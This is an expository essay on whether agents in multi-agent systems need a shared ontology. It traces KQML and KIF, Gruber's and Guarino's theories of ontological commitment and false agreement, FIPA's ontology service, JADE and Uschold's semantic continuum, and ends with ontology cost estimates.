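# Shared ontologies in multi-agent systems: must agents have a common vocabulary to interact?

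## What is a shared ontology, and what must two agents have in common to understand a message?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that exchange messages while each pursues goals with some independence. In computer science, an ontology specifies the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and relations, and the rules that limit what its terms can mean. Agents share an ontology when they all use its terms in the same way. The subject took shape around 1990, when researchers wanted knowledge-based systems from different laboratories to answer one another's queries. The subject has returned with agents that run on large language models and write many of their messages in plain English. In both periods, the problem has been how much two agents must have in common for one to act correctly on a message from the other.

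For example, a buyer agent might ask a seller agent for the price of a printer cartridge, and the seller might reply "100".

### The layers of a message

The reply first has to arrive through a transport protocol, such as TCP or HTTP, which moves bytes between machines. The buyer's program then has to split the bytes into fields, which requires both sides to use the same syntax. It also has to identify the type of message, because the same "100" could be a statement of fact, an offer that binds the seller, or a question about whether the buyer would pay that much. The content is in a separate language, formal or natural, which the program must also be able to process. Finally, understanding depends on the terms in that language and on what each program does with a word such as "price".

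KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), a message format from the early 1990s, has a place for most of these. The buyer's question might look like this:

```
(ask-one
   :content   (PRICE cartridge-7 ?price)
   :receiver  seller
   :language  KIF
   :ontology  office-supplies)
```

The opening word is the message type, or *performative*, a term from the philosophical theory of speech acts. This one requests a single answer. The `:language` field names the content language, and the `:ontology` field names the ontology that defines PRICE. *The KQML Language*, an early description of the format, contains a query in the same form for the price of an IBM share, with an ontology labelled NYSE-TICKS. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it begins and ends, so routing programs can deliver a message using only its labels, whatever language the content is in. But the format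 does not check that both programs use PRICE as the ontology defines it, because naming an ontology does not put its rules into either program. The later FIPA message format has the same weakness.

Finin, Labrou and Mayfield (1995) illustrate the problem in *KQML as an agent communication language* with a physicist and a car enthusiast who talk about "fast" cars. Both speak English, but they understand velocity differently. They argue that translating between formal languages is not enough, because every knowledge base relies on implicit assumptions about what its symbols mean, and the two applications must share those too. Agents also need an interaction protocol, a strategy that governs the exchange, which can range from the simple "find someone who knows and ask" to an elaborate negotiation scheme.

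Thirty years later, the layers have new names, but the top one, which covers meaning, still has much the same gap. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts current agent protocols into communication, syntactic and semantic layers. In its example, a protocol can carry and parse the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" without fault and still leave open which Springfield is meant. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a well-formed request for a flight to New York. The receiving agent can guess an airport, ask which one is meant, or refuse.

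A price of "100" is ambiguous in several ways. It may be in dollars or cents, may or may not include tax, and may cover one cartridge or a box of ten. The buyer can therefore pay a hundred times what its owner expected even when every layer below the meaning of the terms works perfectly.

### From a word list to an ontology

A vocabulary is a list of terms: *price*, *amount*, *currency*, *charge*. Two programs that hold the same list know which words they may use and nothing else. An ontology adds rules, usually in the form of logical axioms. Four would settle most of the trouble with the cartridge:

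1. Every price *p* has exactly one amount, which is positive, and exactly one currency.
2. The amount counts the smallest unit of the currency: value(*p*) = amount(*p*) × smallest-unit(currency(*p*)).
3. Every price has exactly one sale unit, such as a piece, a box or a kilogram.
4. The charge for *k* sale units is *k* times the price, with nothing added: charge(*k*, *p*) = *k* × value(*p*).

Given these, "100" with the currency "US dollar" and the sale unit "piece" means one dollar for one cartridge, tax included. Unlike the word list alone, they also let a program calculate that three cartridges cost 300 cents and reject a quotation that has no currency, because it breaks axiom 1.

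Published specifications contain pieces of such an ontology, often in ordinary prose. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a specification for purchases between software platforms and businesses, specifies amounts in "Minor units (cents)", which is axiom 2. Its checkout rules leave axiom 3 to the business, which determines the sale basis for each item, and quantities are whole-number steps in that basis. GS1's *Price Specification*, an entry in a product-standards organisation's web vocabulary, defines a price as a value plus a currency code and declares the term an exact match for the one in schema.org, a widely used vocabulary for data on web pages. Schema.org differs from axiom 4 on tax, because its property *valueAddedTaxIncluded* lets each seller state whether the price includes value-added tax. An ontology can therefore settle a disputed point for everybody or supply a term with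 which each party declares its own practice. The declaration only helps if sellers fill it in and buyers' programs read it.

An ontology differs from both a knowledge base and a conceptualization. A knowledge base stores facts, most of which depend on the current state of the world, such as that cartridge 7 costs one dollar today and that there are forty in the warehouse. An ontology contains what the community takes to be true because of what the words mean, whatever the state of the warehouse. A conceptualization is the view of the world that the words express, independent of any language. English *apple* and Italian *mela* belong to different vocabularies and are defined in different ontologies, but they share a conceptualization.

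### The Knowledge Sharing Effort and ontological commitment

KQML and much of this way of thinking came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, an American research initiative whose sponsors included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation. *Enabling Technology for Knowledge Sharing* (Neches, Fikes and colleagues, 1991) set out its programme. The paper started from the cost of building knowledge bases, since developers built nearly every one from scratch, even when earlier systems in the same field, such as medicine, already contained much of the material. It identifies four obstacles to reuse. Systems used different representation languages, languages within a single family had split into dialects, and there was no agreed way for one system to query another. Even if engineers solved these three problems, two knowledge bases could still organise their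 subject around different basic terms.

A separate working group took on each obstacle. The group concerned with queries produced KQML, and the group concerned with translation produced KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format), a version of first-order logic intended as a common intermediate language. Translating directly between *n* languages requires *n*(*n* − 1) translators, while translating through KIF requires 2*n*, so ten languages need twenty translators instead of ninety. However, KIF does not replace an ontology. Finin and colleagues give the example of a personnel record, `(salary 015-46-3946 widgets 72000)`. Any program that parses KIF can read this record, but the record doesn't specify whether 72000 is a yearly sum or which currency it is in. Someone still has to write the rules that define what the record means, though they can write them in KIF.

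A third group tried to remove arbitrary differences between the dialects of a single language family. The fourth worked on common ontologies, and the definition that the field still quotes comes from this circle. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, called an ontology "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". For agents, the more useful part of Gruber's account is *ontological commitment*. An agent is committed to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions, regardless of how it stores its data or whether it contains a copy of the axioms.

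Commitment to a shared ontology requires only that when the seller quotes a price, the quotation and the later charge fit the definition. In Gruber's words, commitment guarantees "consistency, but not completeness", so the seller need not answer every question that the vocabulary makes it possible to ask. The seller need not reveal what it paid for the cartridge, and the buyer need not reveal its budget. They can also disagree about whether the cartridge is worth a dollar.

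Gruber also thought that a good ontology should commit its users to no more than the exchange requires, and that its definitions should not depend on how data is encoded. In a case study in the same paper, a first definition of "physical quantity" required a double-precision number and one of seven standard units. Gruber rejected both requirements because neither the precision of a computer's arithmetic nor a particular list of units is part of what a quantity is. The revised version treats magnitude and unit of measure as general classes. By that standard, axiom 2 above is suspect, since a price of one dollar is the same whether a message gives it as 1.00 or as 100. An ontologist who followed Gruber would probably move the rule about cents into the specification of the message format, where the two agents would still have to agree on it.

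### Intended models and false agreement

Gruber's definition relies on the word "conceptualization" and is little help when two agents commit to the same text but differ over what it describes. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, treated this case mathematically.

A language *L* here means a set of terms. A *model* of *L* is one complete way of applying those terms to a set of things. It fixes, for example, which objects are cartridges and which number is the price of each cartridge. There are vastly many models, and most are absurd. Guarino uses possible situations to specify which ones a user of the language has in mind. *D* is the set of things under discussion, and *W* is the set of situations they could be in. For blocks on a table, the meaning of "above" is a rule that gives, for every arrangement, the list of which blocks are above which. A single list would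 not be enough, because the list changes whenever somebody moves a block. Formally, the rule is a function from *W* to sets of pairs drawn from *D*, and Guarino calls such a function a conceptual relation. A conceptualization is the triple of *D*, *W* and a set of conceptual relations.

An ontological commitment, in Guarino's narrower use of the phrase, ties each term of *L* to a thing in *D* or to one of these relations. The *intended models* are those that correspond to some situation in *W* under that tie. An ontology is a set of axioms whose models should include all the intended ones and as few others as possible, though in practice they always include some unintended ones.

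From this Guarino concludes that two systems that use the same language can communicate only if their sets of intended models overlap. Since each ontology admits more models than its users intend, the models of the two ontologies can overlap even when the intended models do not.

Suppose both agents in the cartridge example adopt axioms 1 to 3 and replace axiom 4 with a weaker one, which says that the charge is never less than the price times the quantity. This rule is true for both agents, and whoever wrote it may have chosen it because some sellers add tax at the till and others do not. For one cartridge priced in dollars, models differ only in the price *p* and the charge *q*, both in cents. The axioms allow every pair in which *p* is positive and *q* is at least *p*. The buyer's code treats a price as the full sum due, so its intended models are the pairs with *q* = *p*. The seller's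 code adds 20 per cent tax, so its intended models are the pairs with *q* = 1.2*p*. On a graph, these are two straight lines from the origin. Both lie inside the region that the axioms allow, and they meet only where *p* is zero, which axiom 1 excludes.

So the two agents accept exactly the same axioms. The seller sends "the price is 100", the buyer accepts, and neither program can find a contradiction. Then the buyer sets aside 100 cents and the seller charges 120. In lecture slides, Guarino (2006) labelled the region where this happens the "area of false agreement". The original axiom 4 would have eliminated this region because it admits only the line *q* = *p*. A single old invoice from the seller, with a price of 100 and a charge of 120, would then have exposed the conflict before the sale.

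Gruber's advice to commit to as little as possible therefore has a drawback. Weak axioms are easy for many parties to accept partly because they let those parties differ. Gruber saw this tension and answered that once a distinction is worth making, its definition should be as tight as possible. That seems right, but the designer must still foresee which distinctions will matter, and whoever wrote the weaker rule did not think tax would.

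Overlap between the agents' intended models is necessary for understanding but does not guarantee it. If the word "charge" were removed from the vocabulary, the agents could speak only of prices, and each model would be a single positive number. The buyer and the seller would then have the same set of intended models, even though one means a sum with tax and the other a sum without. Guarino concedes that a set of intended models excludes some absurd interpretations without really describing what the words mean. In the cartridge case, the difference becomes visible only through a second term that both programs tie to the same event, the movement of money between accounts. An axiom that connects a doubtful term to something both agents can observe is more useful than one that connects it to other doubtful terms.

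Guarino concluded that it is more convenient for systems to agree on a single top-level ontology, covering very general notions such as object, event and time, than to look for common ground between local ones. The example only partly supports this. A common ontology did not protect the buyer, because it was imprecise about tax, the one point where the two programs differed, and a top-level ontology would be even less precise about it.

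Neuhaus, in *On the Definition of 'Ontology'*, finds several absurd consequences in a later version of the formal account, by Guarino, Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab. If an ontology must approximate the intended models "as well as possible", then any set of axioms that could be improved by adding another is not an ontology, and hardly any existing ontology qualifies. If all the intended models concern one fixed set of things, then an ontology of subway systems should include an axiom stating the exact number of things in that set, counting every possible passenger, train and platform. And if conceptualizations are in people's minds, as the later version holds, then an ontologist's mind would have to contain every situation a subway could be in. These objections weaken the account as a definition more than they weaken the argument about overlap, which needs only the idea that a user of a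 term would accept some situations as fitting it and not others. For a program, the argument does not even need to appeal to a mind. What the seller's agent "intends" by *price* is evident from what its code does with the number when it draws up the invoice, so the argument again rests on Gruber's observable actions.

### Written down or not, the same or not

The seller's rule about tax existed only in its code. The ontology service specification from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body (FIPA, 2000), distinguishes explicit ontologies, which designers store in declarative form outside the agents, from implicit ones, which exist only in the way the software works. For agents that run on language models, prompts and the trained model count as implicit, as code does. There are degrees between explicit and implicit, and Michael Uschold has described a continuum of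 more and less formal ways to encode meaning.

An ontology may or may not be explicit, and it may be common to the agents or differ between them. Discussions of shared ontologies often confuse these two distinctions, but all four combinations occur. The Universal Commerce Protocol's rule on cents is explicit and common to every program that follows the protocol. Ontologies can also be explicit but different. Neches and colleagues imagine one knowledge base that divides objects into physical and abstract ones, and another that divides them into decomposable objects, nondecomposable objects, conscious beings and non-conscious things. Anybody can read both hierarchies, but can't tell from reading them how to match their categories.

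For a long time, ontologies in agent research were normally implicit and common. In 2002, Cranefield, Willmott and Finin observed in *Introduction to the special issue on ontologies in agent systems* that most multi-agent systems had been small and had stayed inside single laboratories. Their developers had little need to publish an ontology, and an unwritten agreement about terms was no doubt enough for many projects. The remaining combination, implicit and differing, is the dangerous one. For example, a travel agent whose developer took "New York" to mean Kennedy airport might be connected to a booking agent whose developer took it to mean any airport that serves the city. With no written ontologies to compare, neither developer has a reason to suspect that the other uses the term differently.

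A system can be in more than one of these conditions at once. The buyer and seller of the cartridge shared an explicit ontology for amount, currency and sale unit, but made different implicit assumptions about tax. Asking the two questions about each assumption is therefore more accurate than asking them about the system as a whole.

### What counts as reliable interaction

Engineers often call communication "reliable" if every message arrives in order despite network faults, and Yuan and colleagues use the word this way for their communication layer. The question of whether agents need a shared ontology concerns a more demanding kind of reliability. Here, interaction is reliable when receivers interpret messages as the senders intended, a person or program detects any misinterpretation, and new agents can join without anyone rewriting the old ones.

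Two agents may interpret each other correctly without being able to detect a misunderstanding. Two programs by one developer, for example, may work together for years but have no way to notice when an update changes what "price" means in one of them. Noticing such errors requires checking more than the message's format, for instance by asking a question back, confirming the total before payment, or testing the result against a rule. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 current protocols for support for clarification, context alignment and verification. They found fairly explicit support in only a few, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's widely used standard for connecting models to tools, had little or no support in any of the three areas. It can describe a function called `book_flight` down to the type of each parameter, but it cannot ensure that both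 sides agree on what a booking entails. Developers then add the missing support in prompts and wrapper code, where the next team cannot see it.

In a closed system, one team builds all the agents, while an open system also admits agents built by strangers. FIPA considered explicit ontologies necessary for open systems because, without them, agents from different programmers and organisations would need to have the same ontology already built in. A team that writes both the buyer and the seller can agree on how to handle tax in a short conversation. A developer who adds a third agent a year later, and has never met that team, must find the rule in a document, infer it from past invoices, or build an agent that asks.

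## Did the agent standards require a shared ontology?

FIPA, a Swiss non-profit organisation of companies and universities founded in 1996, tried to write a complete set of standards for agents from different makers. Its model of communication assumed that two agents in conversation shared an ontology of their subject and a common understanding of message types and protocols. But designers could leave the ontology in the agents' code, and messages did not have to name it.

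### A parameter that senders may omit

FIPA's (2002) standard for message structure defines thirteen parameters. One gives the type of message, three identify the participants, one holds the content, three describe the content (its language, encoding and ontology), and five keep track of the conversation. Only the type is mandatory, although FIPA expected most messages to also have a sender, a receiver and content.

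The message below, adapted from a FIPA example, includes the ontology parameter. In it, a grocer's agent asks an orchard's agent for an offer on fifty boxes of plums. The message type, `cfp`, means "call for proposals", and `true` means that the grocer attaches no further condition.

```
(cfp
   :sender    grocer
   :receiver  orchard
   :language  fipa-sl
   :ontology  fruit-market
   :content   "((action orchard (sell plum 50)) true)")
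```

Without the parameter, the message is still legal:

```
(cfp
   :sender    grocer
   :receiver  orchard
   :language  fipa-sl
   :content   "((action orchard (sell plum 50)) true)")
```

Neither version contains the word "box", which appears only in the English sentence that introduces FIPA's example. The orchard's agent has to get the unit from the fruit-market ontology or from what its developer already knew.

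Suppose a stranger built the orchard's agent. If the message names an ontology, the agent can look for `fruit-market` among the names of the ontologies it supports and work out an offer if it finds a match. Otherwise, it can reply `not-understood`, ask the grocer to use a different ontology, or look for a service that holds the definitions. If the message names no ontology, the agent can still recognise a call for proposals and parse the content, but it can only guess what `plum` and `50` mean. A program designed to avoid guessing would reply `not-understood`. A program that happens to use the symbol `plum` would probably quote a price, perhaps for fifty kilograms.

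A name reduces this risk without removing it. FIPA noted that two services might register the same name for two different ontologies.

FIPA let senders omit the ontology parameter because, in many situations, the community of agents already understands which ontology applies. A receiver may be able to deduce an omitted value from the context of the conversation, but FIPA specified no method for doing so and warned that implementations which omit parameters are therefore not guaranteed to work together. Omitting the parameter suits developers who know one another, but an agent from outside lacks the context it would need to deduce the ontology, so in practice the warning applies to open systems.

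### The Ontology Agent

FIPA specified an optional service for designers who wrote their ontologies down. A dedicated program, the Ontology Agent, gives other agents access to ontologies on one or more servers. It can help them find public ontologies, and it can add, change or remove definitions on request. It also answers queries about terms. For example, an agent for a picture archive can use it to look up whether a request for diseased citrus covers lemons and oranges. The Ontology Agent can also help two agents find an ontology they share, or translate between their own. FIPA's example translates `(temperature today (F 50))` into the Italian `(temperatura oggi (C 10))`, converting the unit as well as the words.

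A platform need not have an Ontology Agent, and an Ontology Agent need not perform all of these tasks. It must be able to take part in a conversation about each task, but it may reply that it cannot do it. FIPA considered translation and the search for a shared ontology very difficult in general and sometimes impossible.

Agents need common terms even to ask about ontologies. FIPA fixed these terms, such as `class`, `instance-of` and `subclass-of`, in a "meta-ontology" taken from Open Knowledge Base Connectivity (OKBC), an existing interface to knowledge bases. Designers could use any language inside an agent, but everything sent to or from the Ontology Agent had to use the meta-ontology's terms. Two agents with different ontologies of fruit therefore still had to share the meta-ontology to use the service.

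Suppose agent A uses an ontology O1 and wants a service from agent B. FIPA described several ways to proceed:

1. A sends the request and names O1. B performs the service if it understands O1 and otherwise replies `not-understood`.
2. A asks the Directory Facilitator, a yellow-pages agent with which other agents register their services, for a provider that supports O1. FIPA thought this was probably the most common method.
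3. A asks an Ontology Agent whether B knows O1 under another name, or knows a larger ontology that includes O1.
4. A finds an agent that translates between O1 and B's ontology, and sends its messages through the translator.

Searching the directory avoids the problem of different ontologies, since A goes to another provider. FIPA worked through an example of the other option, asking an Ontology Agent. A merchant's agent sends out a call for proposals in an ontology named `sell-wholesale-products`. A customer's agent knows only a simpler one, `sell-products`, so it cannot interpret the call, but it has some reason to think the call matters, perhaps because another agent recommended it. The customer's agent asks the directory for Ontology Agents that deal with electronic commerce, and one of these replies that the wholesale ontology extends the simple one. The customer's agent then asks the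 merchant's agent whether they can use `sell-products` instead. It could also have skipped the search and asked the merchant's agent which other ontologies would do.

### Six relations between ontologies

The customer's agent succeeds because somebody has recorded that one ontology extends the other. Extension is one of six relations between ontologies that FIPA defined for an Ontology Agent to record.

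| Relation | Meaning | FIPA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | One ontology has all the symbols of the other and preserves the properties it states | One ontology divides fruit into apples, lemons and oranges. The extended one adds citrus as a class of fruit that contains lemons and oranges. A lemon is still a fruit. |
| Identical | Both have the same vocabulary, axioms and representation language | Two mirror copies of a file, possibly under different names |
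| Equivalent | Both have the same vocabulary and axioms, but may use different representation languages | One version in XML and one in Ontolingua, a language for ontologies |
| Strongly translatable | Every term has a translation, the axioms still hold, and no information disappears | An English ontology with citrus, apple, pear, lemon and orange, into a French one that has all of these and grapefruit |
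| Weakly translatable | Some information may disappear, but no contradiction arises | The same French ontology, into an English one that has only fruit, lemon, orange and apple |
| Approximately translatable | Translation may introduce contradictions | Coriander in Chinese and in European cooking |

Identical ontologies are also equivalent, and equivalent ontologies are strongly translatable in both directions. Strong translatability implies weak translatability, which implies approximate translatability. A translation may work in only one direction. The larger English fruit ontology translates strongly into the French one, but not the reverse, because the English ontology has no term for *pamplemousse* (grapefruit).

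In the coriander example, an ontology for Chinese cooking classifies coriander as a kind of parsley, because cooks use the leaves. An ontology for European cooking classifies it as a kind of pepper, because European cooks use only the seeds. Both terms refer to the same plant, so FIPA thought it useful to translate one as the other, even though some of what is true of coriander in one ontology is false in the other. An agent that orders coriander for a Chinese recipe from a European supplier might therefore receive seeds.

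FIPA's own examples suggest how easily people misjudge these relations. In the larger English ontology, "a Citrus is either a Lemon or an Orange". If that rules out other kinds, an agent may infer that a citrus fruit that is not a lemon is an orange. In the French ontology it could be a grapefruit, so the English axiom would be false after translation and the pair would fail FIPA's test for strong translatability. The example works only if the sentence lists some kinds of citrus without excluding others. FIPA also calls an ontology of cars equivalent to its complete French translation, although its own definition requires equivalent ontologies to have the same vocabulary.

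FIPA noted that when the languages are expressive enough, it can be undecidable whether two ontologies are even identical. People will therefore often have to work out and record the relation between ontologies by hand, and an agent that uses the record relies on their judgement.

Guarino's false agreement can occur even when the ontologies are identical. FIPA gave the example of two copies of the same fruit hierarchy, one in an application where fruits are solid objects and the other in an application where they are quantities of fruit stuff. An order for fifty apples might mean fifty pieces in the first and fifty kilograms in the second. Like Guarino, FIPA favoured a common top-level ontology, though it thought the problem unavoidable in principle.

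### Optional in one place, necessary in another

Two of FIPA's statements about ontologies seem to conflict. FIPA wrote that agents with implicit ontologies can still achieve "full agent communication and understanding", but also that explicit ontologies are "necessary" for agents to communicate in an open environment.

The two statements are compatible because the second is about developers who don't know each other and so cannot agree on an unwritten ontology as a single team can. FIPA called the requirement that they already share one "a strong constraint". Meeting it is not impossible, since two developers who have never met might follow the same trade custom, so "necessary" goes slightly further than FIPA's argument. But nobody could build an open system on such coincidences. Agents with implicit ontologies also cannot use the Ontology Agent, because it has no written ontology to look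 up, compare or translate.

FIPA required agents to share an ontology in every case. It saw writing the ontology down as the way for agents unfamiliar with each other to meet that requirement.

### JADE: the ontology as a Java class

JADE (Java Agent Development Framework), from Telecom Italia's laboratories, was one of the most widely used platforms that followed the FIPA standards. It has built-in support for ontologies because messages carry text, while Java programs handle information most easily as objects. In an example from JADE's documentation, the string `(Person :name Giovanni :age 33)` represents a man in a message. Inside an agent, the same information is stored as an object of the class `Person`, so the program can read his age without parsing text.

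Three components convert between the two forms. A *codec* handles the syntax of a content language. An *ontology* is a Java object that holds a schema, including slots, for every concept, predicate and action in the domain. The *content manager* keeps the codecs and ontologies that the developer has registered. To fill a message, it uses the content language and ontology indicated in the message's fields. JADE raises an exception if the ontology has no schema for a type in the content. It also checks values against the schemas, for instance that Giovanni's age is an integer.

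*Creating Ontologies by Means of the Bean-Ontology Class* (Cancedda and Caire, 2010) describes a shortcut by which JADE derives the schemas from ordinary Java classes. In its music shop example, a CD must have at least one track and a single must have exactly two, so an offer of a single with three tracks would break the rules. Slots are optional unless the developer marks them as mandatory, so the check would accept a price with no currency if a developer forgot to mark the currency slot.

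These checks catch many programming errors, but they mostly concern form. JADE can confirm that an age is a whole number without confirming that both agents count it in years. The receiver uses the ontology name in a message only to look up a schema in its own program, so both programs must contain the ontology before the conversation starts. Briola, Locoro and Mascardi criticised JADE on these grounds in *Ontology Agents in FIPA-compliant Platforms* (2008). Developers have to turn every entity of the ontology into Java classes and objects when they write the agent, which does little to help agents that have never met before and need to agree on an ontology when they do. JADE's ontologies are easier to find, read and reuse than assumptions scattered through an agent's behaviour, but they are still part of the agent's code.

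### The book traders

JADE agents can also interact through messages that name neither a content language nor an ontology, as in Caire's (2009) introductory tutorial, *JADE Programming for Beginners*. In the tutorial, a buyer agent looks for a book on behalf of its user. Once a minute, it sends every known seller a call for proposals whose content is just the book's title. A seller that has the book replies with a proposal whose content is just a number, such as "30". The buyer reads each number as an integer, picks the lowest, and sends an acceptance whose content is again just the title.

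In the same tutorial, Caire writes that sender and receiver must give symbols the same meaning to communicate effectively. The book traders meet that condition because one developer wrote both sides and knew that the text of a proposal is a price. Caire treats ontologies as an advanced feature and refers readers to other guides, which is reasonable for beginners. Still, the example shows that agents on a platform that follows FIPA's standards can trade without a written ontology.

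The sellers also register in the directory under the service type `book-selling`, again without specifying a language or an ontology, so that buyers can discover new sellers. If a new seller replied "12.50", the buyer's program would stop with an error, because the text is not an integer. A difference in units would cause no error. If one seller offered the book for 850 cents and a new one offered it for 9 dollars, both sending only the number, the buyer would choose the 9 and pay fifty cents more. The acceptance repeats only the title, so the seller could not see what price the buyer thought it had agreed to. Caire's example leaves out payment, which would reveal the difference.

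Elsewhere in the tutorial, one agent informs another that "Today it's raining", in a message that gives its language as English and its ontology as `Weather-forecast-ontology`. The code sets that name as plain text, with no definitions attached to it. A developer can therefore fill in the ontology parameter without having an ontology. The developer of the book traders left the parameter empty despite relying on one.

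### What became of the standards

FIPA's ontology service had few users. In *Implementation of FIPA Ontology Service* (2001), Suguri, Kodama and colleagues described the only implementation they knew of, which covered everything except translation. To test it, a programmer who knew databases but had never heard of ontologies adapted an online shopping system that combined several databases and had about 16,000 lines of code. The work took 38.5 hours, including 18 for study and setup, and required 604 new or changed lines.

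The ontology service had modest drawbacks and little clear benefit. Adding another database took about as long with the service as without it, although the team had lost the exact figures. Browsing the catalogue often took over ten seconds longer with it, partly because bugs had forced the team to turn off most of Java's optimisations. Suguri and colleagues suspected that the application was too small to show an advantage, and perhaps the wrong kind of task. It was also a closed system in which one team controlled every part, and FIPA had never claimed that such a system needed an explicit ontology.

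FIPA promoted a specification from "experimental" to "standard" only after implementations by different developers had worked together. The message structure became a standard in December 2002, but *FIPA Ontology Service* (Obitko, 2007) reports that the ontology service was still experimental in 2007. A year later, Briola and colleagues found only a handful of attempts to build an Ontology Agent. None offered all the services, and the platform that Suguri's team had used was no longer available. One reason they gave was that FIPA had tied the service to OKBC, while most people who wrote web ontologies had moved to OWL, and operations did not convert between the two. The other was that it was hard to judge whether terms from two ontologies had the same meaning. Their own Ontology Agent for JADE attempted only this matching task, and in a sample result they published, 7 of the 72 matches it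 found were correct.

Agentcities, a network in which any researcher could deploy agents on public servers, tested the standards more realistically. Around 2002, over 100 organisations in 20 countries were taking part in related projects. Forty agent platforms had registered, and about thirty ran regularly. In *Agent Communication Semantics for Open Environments*, Willmott, Dale and Charlton argued that explicit definitions of meaning were essential, because with so many developers nobody could engineer each interaction by hand. The project chose FIPA's message types, a logical language for the content, and DAML+OIL, a forerunner of OWL, for the ontologies.

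Willmott and colleagues proposed, as a first milestone, that developers should be able to state precisely, outside the running system, what any message means in its context. Research had achieved this only in isolated demonstrations with very limited domains. In many agent systems, developers still wrote tailored code to generate the messages, so the meanings stayed implicit. Although Agentcities was designed for interaction between strangers, Willmott and colleagues expected communication there to be "fragmented, inconsistent" at first and to need considerable human intervention. This was an early assessment, made when the network's developers had only just turned from infrastructure to services.

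FIPA never won the commercial support it hoped for. The organisation dissolved in 2005 and an IEEE standards committee took its place. Most agents today use protocols that come from elsewhere. FIPA's most widely adopted specifications were those for managing agents and for the message language, and JADE's developers kept releasing new versions that used them.

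## What is gained and lost when the ontology stays in the developer's mind?

Caire's book traders could trade without a written ontology because a single developer knew what the number in a proposal meant. By 2002, programs that compared prices on the web also worked without one, although their developers had usually never met the people who published the prices. An unwritten ontology can be enough even between strangers, at least for some tasks, but developers get little warning when it stops being enough.

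### Four ways to record what a term means

Uschold (2002), in *A semantic continuum on the semantic web*, asked whether a term's meaning is explicit, whether it is expressed in a formal language, and whether it is intended for automated processing. The answers form a scale, on which Uschold marked four "somewhat arbitrary" points. The right-hand column below illustrates each point with the rule that the price of a printer cartridge includes tax.

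| Point on the scale | Uschold's example | The rule on tax |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The label `price` in a data file | Both developers take it for granted |
| Informal | The text that explains what `<h2>` means on a web page | A manual has the sentence "All prices include tax" |
| Formal, for people | A definition in modal logic of the message type *inform* | The manual prints the equation charge(*k*, *p*) = *k* × value(*p*) |
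| Formal, for machines | A definition of "fuel pump" that an agent can look up | The agent loads the equation from a file and applies it |

XML, a common text format for data, lets a developer label a number as a price, but the label has no definition attached, so programmers rely on what most people understand by the word. Informal definitions are written in ordinary prose. Uschold thought that only people could use them directly until computers could process natural language, which language models have since gone a long way towards doing. Formal definitions are more exact, but many are also meant for human readers. Uschold had helped to write the Enterprise Ontology, an ontology of business terms, and its writers did not expect a program to process many of its definitions.

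At the far end of the scale, an agent can handle a term it has not encountered before. In Uschold's example, an agent searching for documents about mechanical devices finds one that mentions a fuel pump. The term links to a definition of a fuel pump as a kind of pump, and a public ontology classifies pumps as mechanical devices, so the agent concludes that the document is relevant.

Everywhere else on the scale, a programmer has to read or guess the meaning and build it into the code. Even a careful written definition leaves room for error at this step. Java has a detailed specification, but Uschold noted that its implementations differed, sometimes subtly, and that users could come to depend on one implementation's quirks.

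### Why shopping agents work

A shopping agent visits many websites and reports the lowest air fare or book price. In 2002, researchers were promoting the Semantic Web, a future web with content that programs could use, and most assumed that it would need formal definitions. Uschold pointed out that shopping agents already used web content without any definitions. A programmer recognised which number on a travel site was the fare and wrote code to extract it and compare it with others, so the agent did not have to work out what a fare was.

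According to Uschold, an ontology can stay in the developer's mind if people widely agree on what a term means and how to write it, programmers correctly build that meaning into their software, and the databases, web pages and applications that use the term all use it in the agreed way. The more fully these conditions hold, the less a program needs a machine-readable definition. Uschold proposed a general law that such definitions matter less as agreement grows.

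The law is plausible. It amounts to the claim that agents can do without a written ontology to the extent that they already share one. But it is not much help to a developer who needs to know how much agreement there is. Uschold suggested that if every travel site labelled its fares with the same tag, shopping agents could do their work. A common tag would make the fares easier to find, but it would not show which fares included a suitcase. Uschold accepted that implicit meanings are "rife with ambiguity" and gave prices in different currencies as an example.

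Shopping agents also have an easier task because they usually show their results to a person, who sees the final price on the seller's page before paying. If the agent mistakes a fare without tax for the full fare, the traveller notices at the checkout and loses a few minutes. When an agent pays by itself, no person sees the price first, so the success of shopping agents is only weak evidence that such an agent could manage with as little explicit ontology.

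### The case for leaving it unwritten

The simplest argument for leaving an ontology implicit is that an explicit one takes months to build. Simperl, Tempich and Sure (2006), in *ONTOCOM*, interviewed engineers from 36 ontology projects, about half of them in industry. The average ontology had 830 entities, including classes, properties and axioms, and took 5.3 months to build. The medians were 330 entities and 2.5 months, because a few large projects raised the averages.

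They used the interviews to calibrate a formula for the effort in person-months:

PM = *A* × Size^α × CD₁ × CD₂ × …

Size is the number of entities in thousands, and *A* is a constant for a project in which everything is normal. Each factor CD is a cost driver, such as the complexity of the subject or the experience of the team, and equals 1 when normal. For the complexity of the conceptual model, a panel of experts set the factor at 0.28 for a plain list of concepts and 1.36 for an ontology with axioms and many constraints. By this estimate, building such an ontology takes almost five times as much work as building a plain list.

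The exponent α, estimated from the project data, was 0.5, so an ontology four times as large takes only twice the effort. Simperl and colleagues found this encouraging for very large ontologies, although they had few examples with more than a thousand entities. But it also means that small ontologies take more effort for their size. One with 20 entities would take about a quarter of the work of one with 330, though it is a sixteenth of the size. The developer of two book-trading agents would have to do that much work to replace a single line of code that reads a number.

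The formula is only a rough guide. Three-quarters of the projects fell within 75 per cent of the predicted effort, and the model implied, oddly, that more capable teams took longer. The suspected reason was that the academics in the sample were more experienced and also spent more time on their ontologies. *ONTOCOM revisited* later recalibrated the model on 148 projects. *F-ONTOCOM* (Malik and Jain, 2021) still described the original as the most prominent cost model for ontologies, in a field that had paid little attention to cost estimation.

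Sixty per cent of the ontologies in the 2006 sample included material borrowed from existing ontologies, which on average supplied half of their entities. But the share of borrowed material had almost no relation to the effort of building the ontology (a correlation of −0.10), and most of the engineers reported major difficulties in translating and modifying what they had borrowed. Keeping an ontology up to date also takes work, which Simperl and colleagues did not measure. Most of the experts who reviewed their model wanted a version that covered it.

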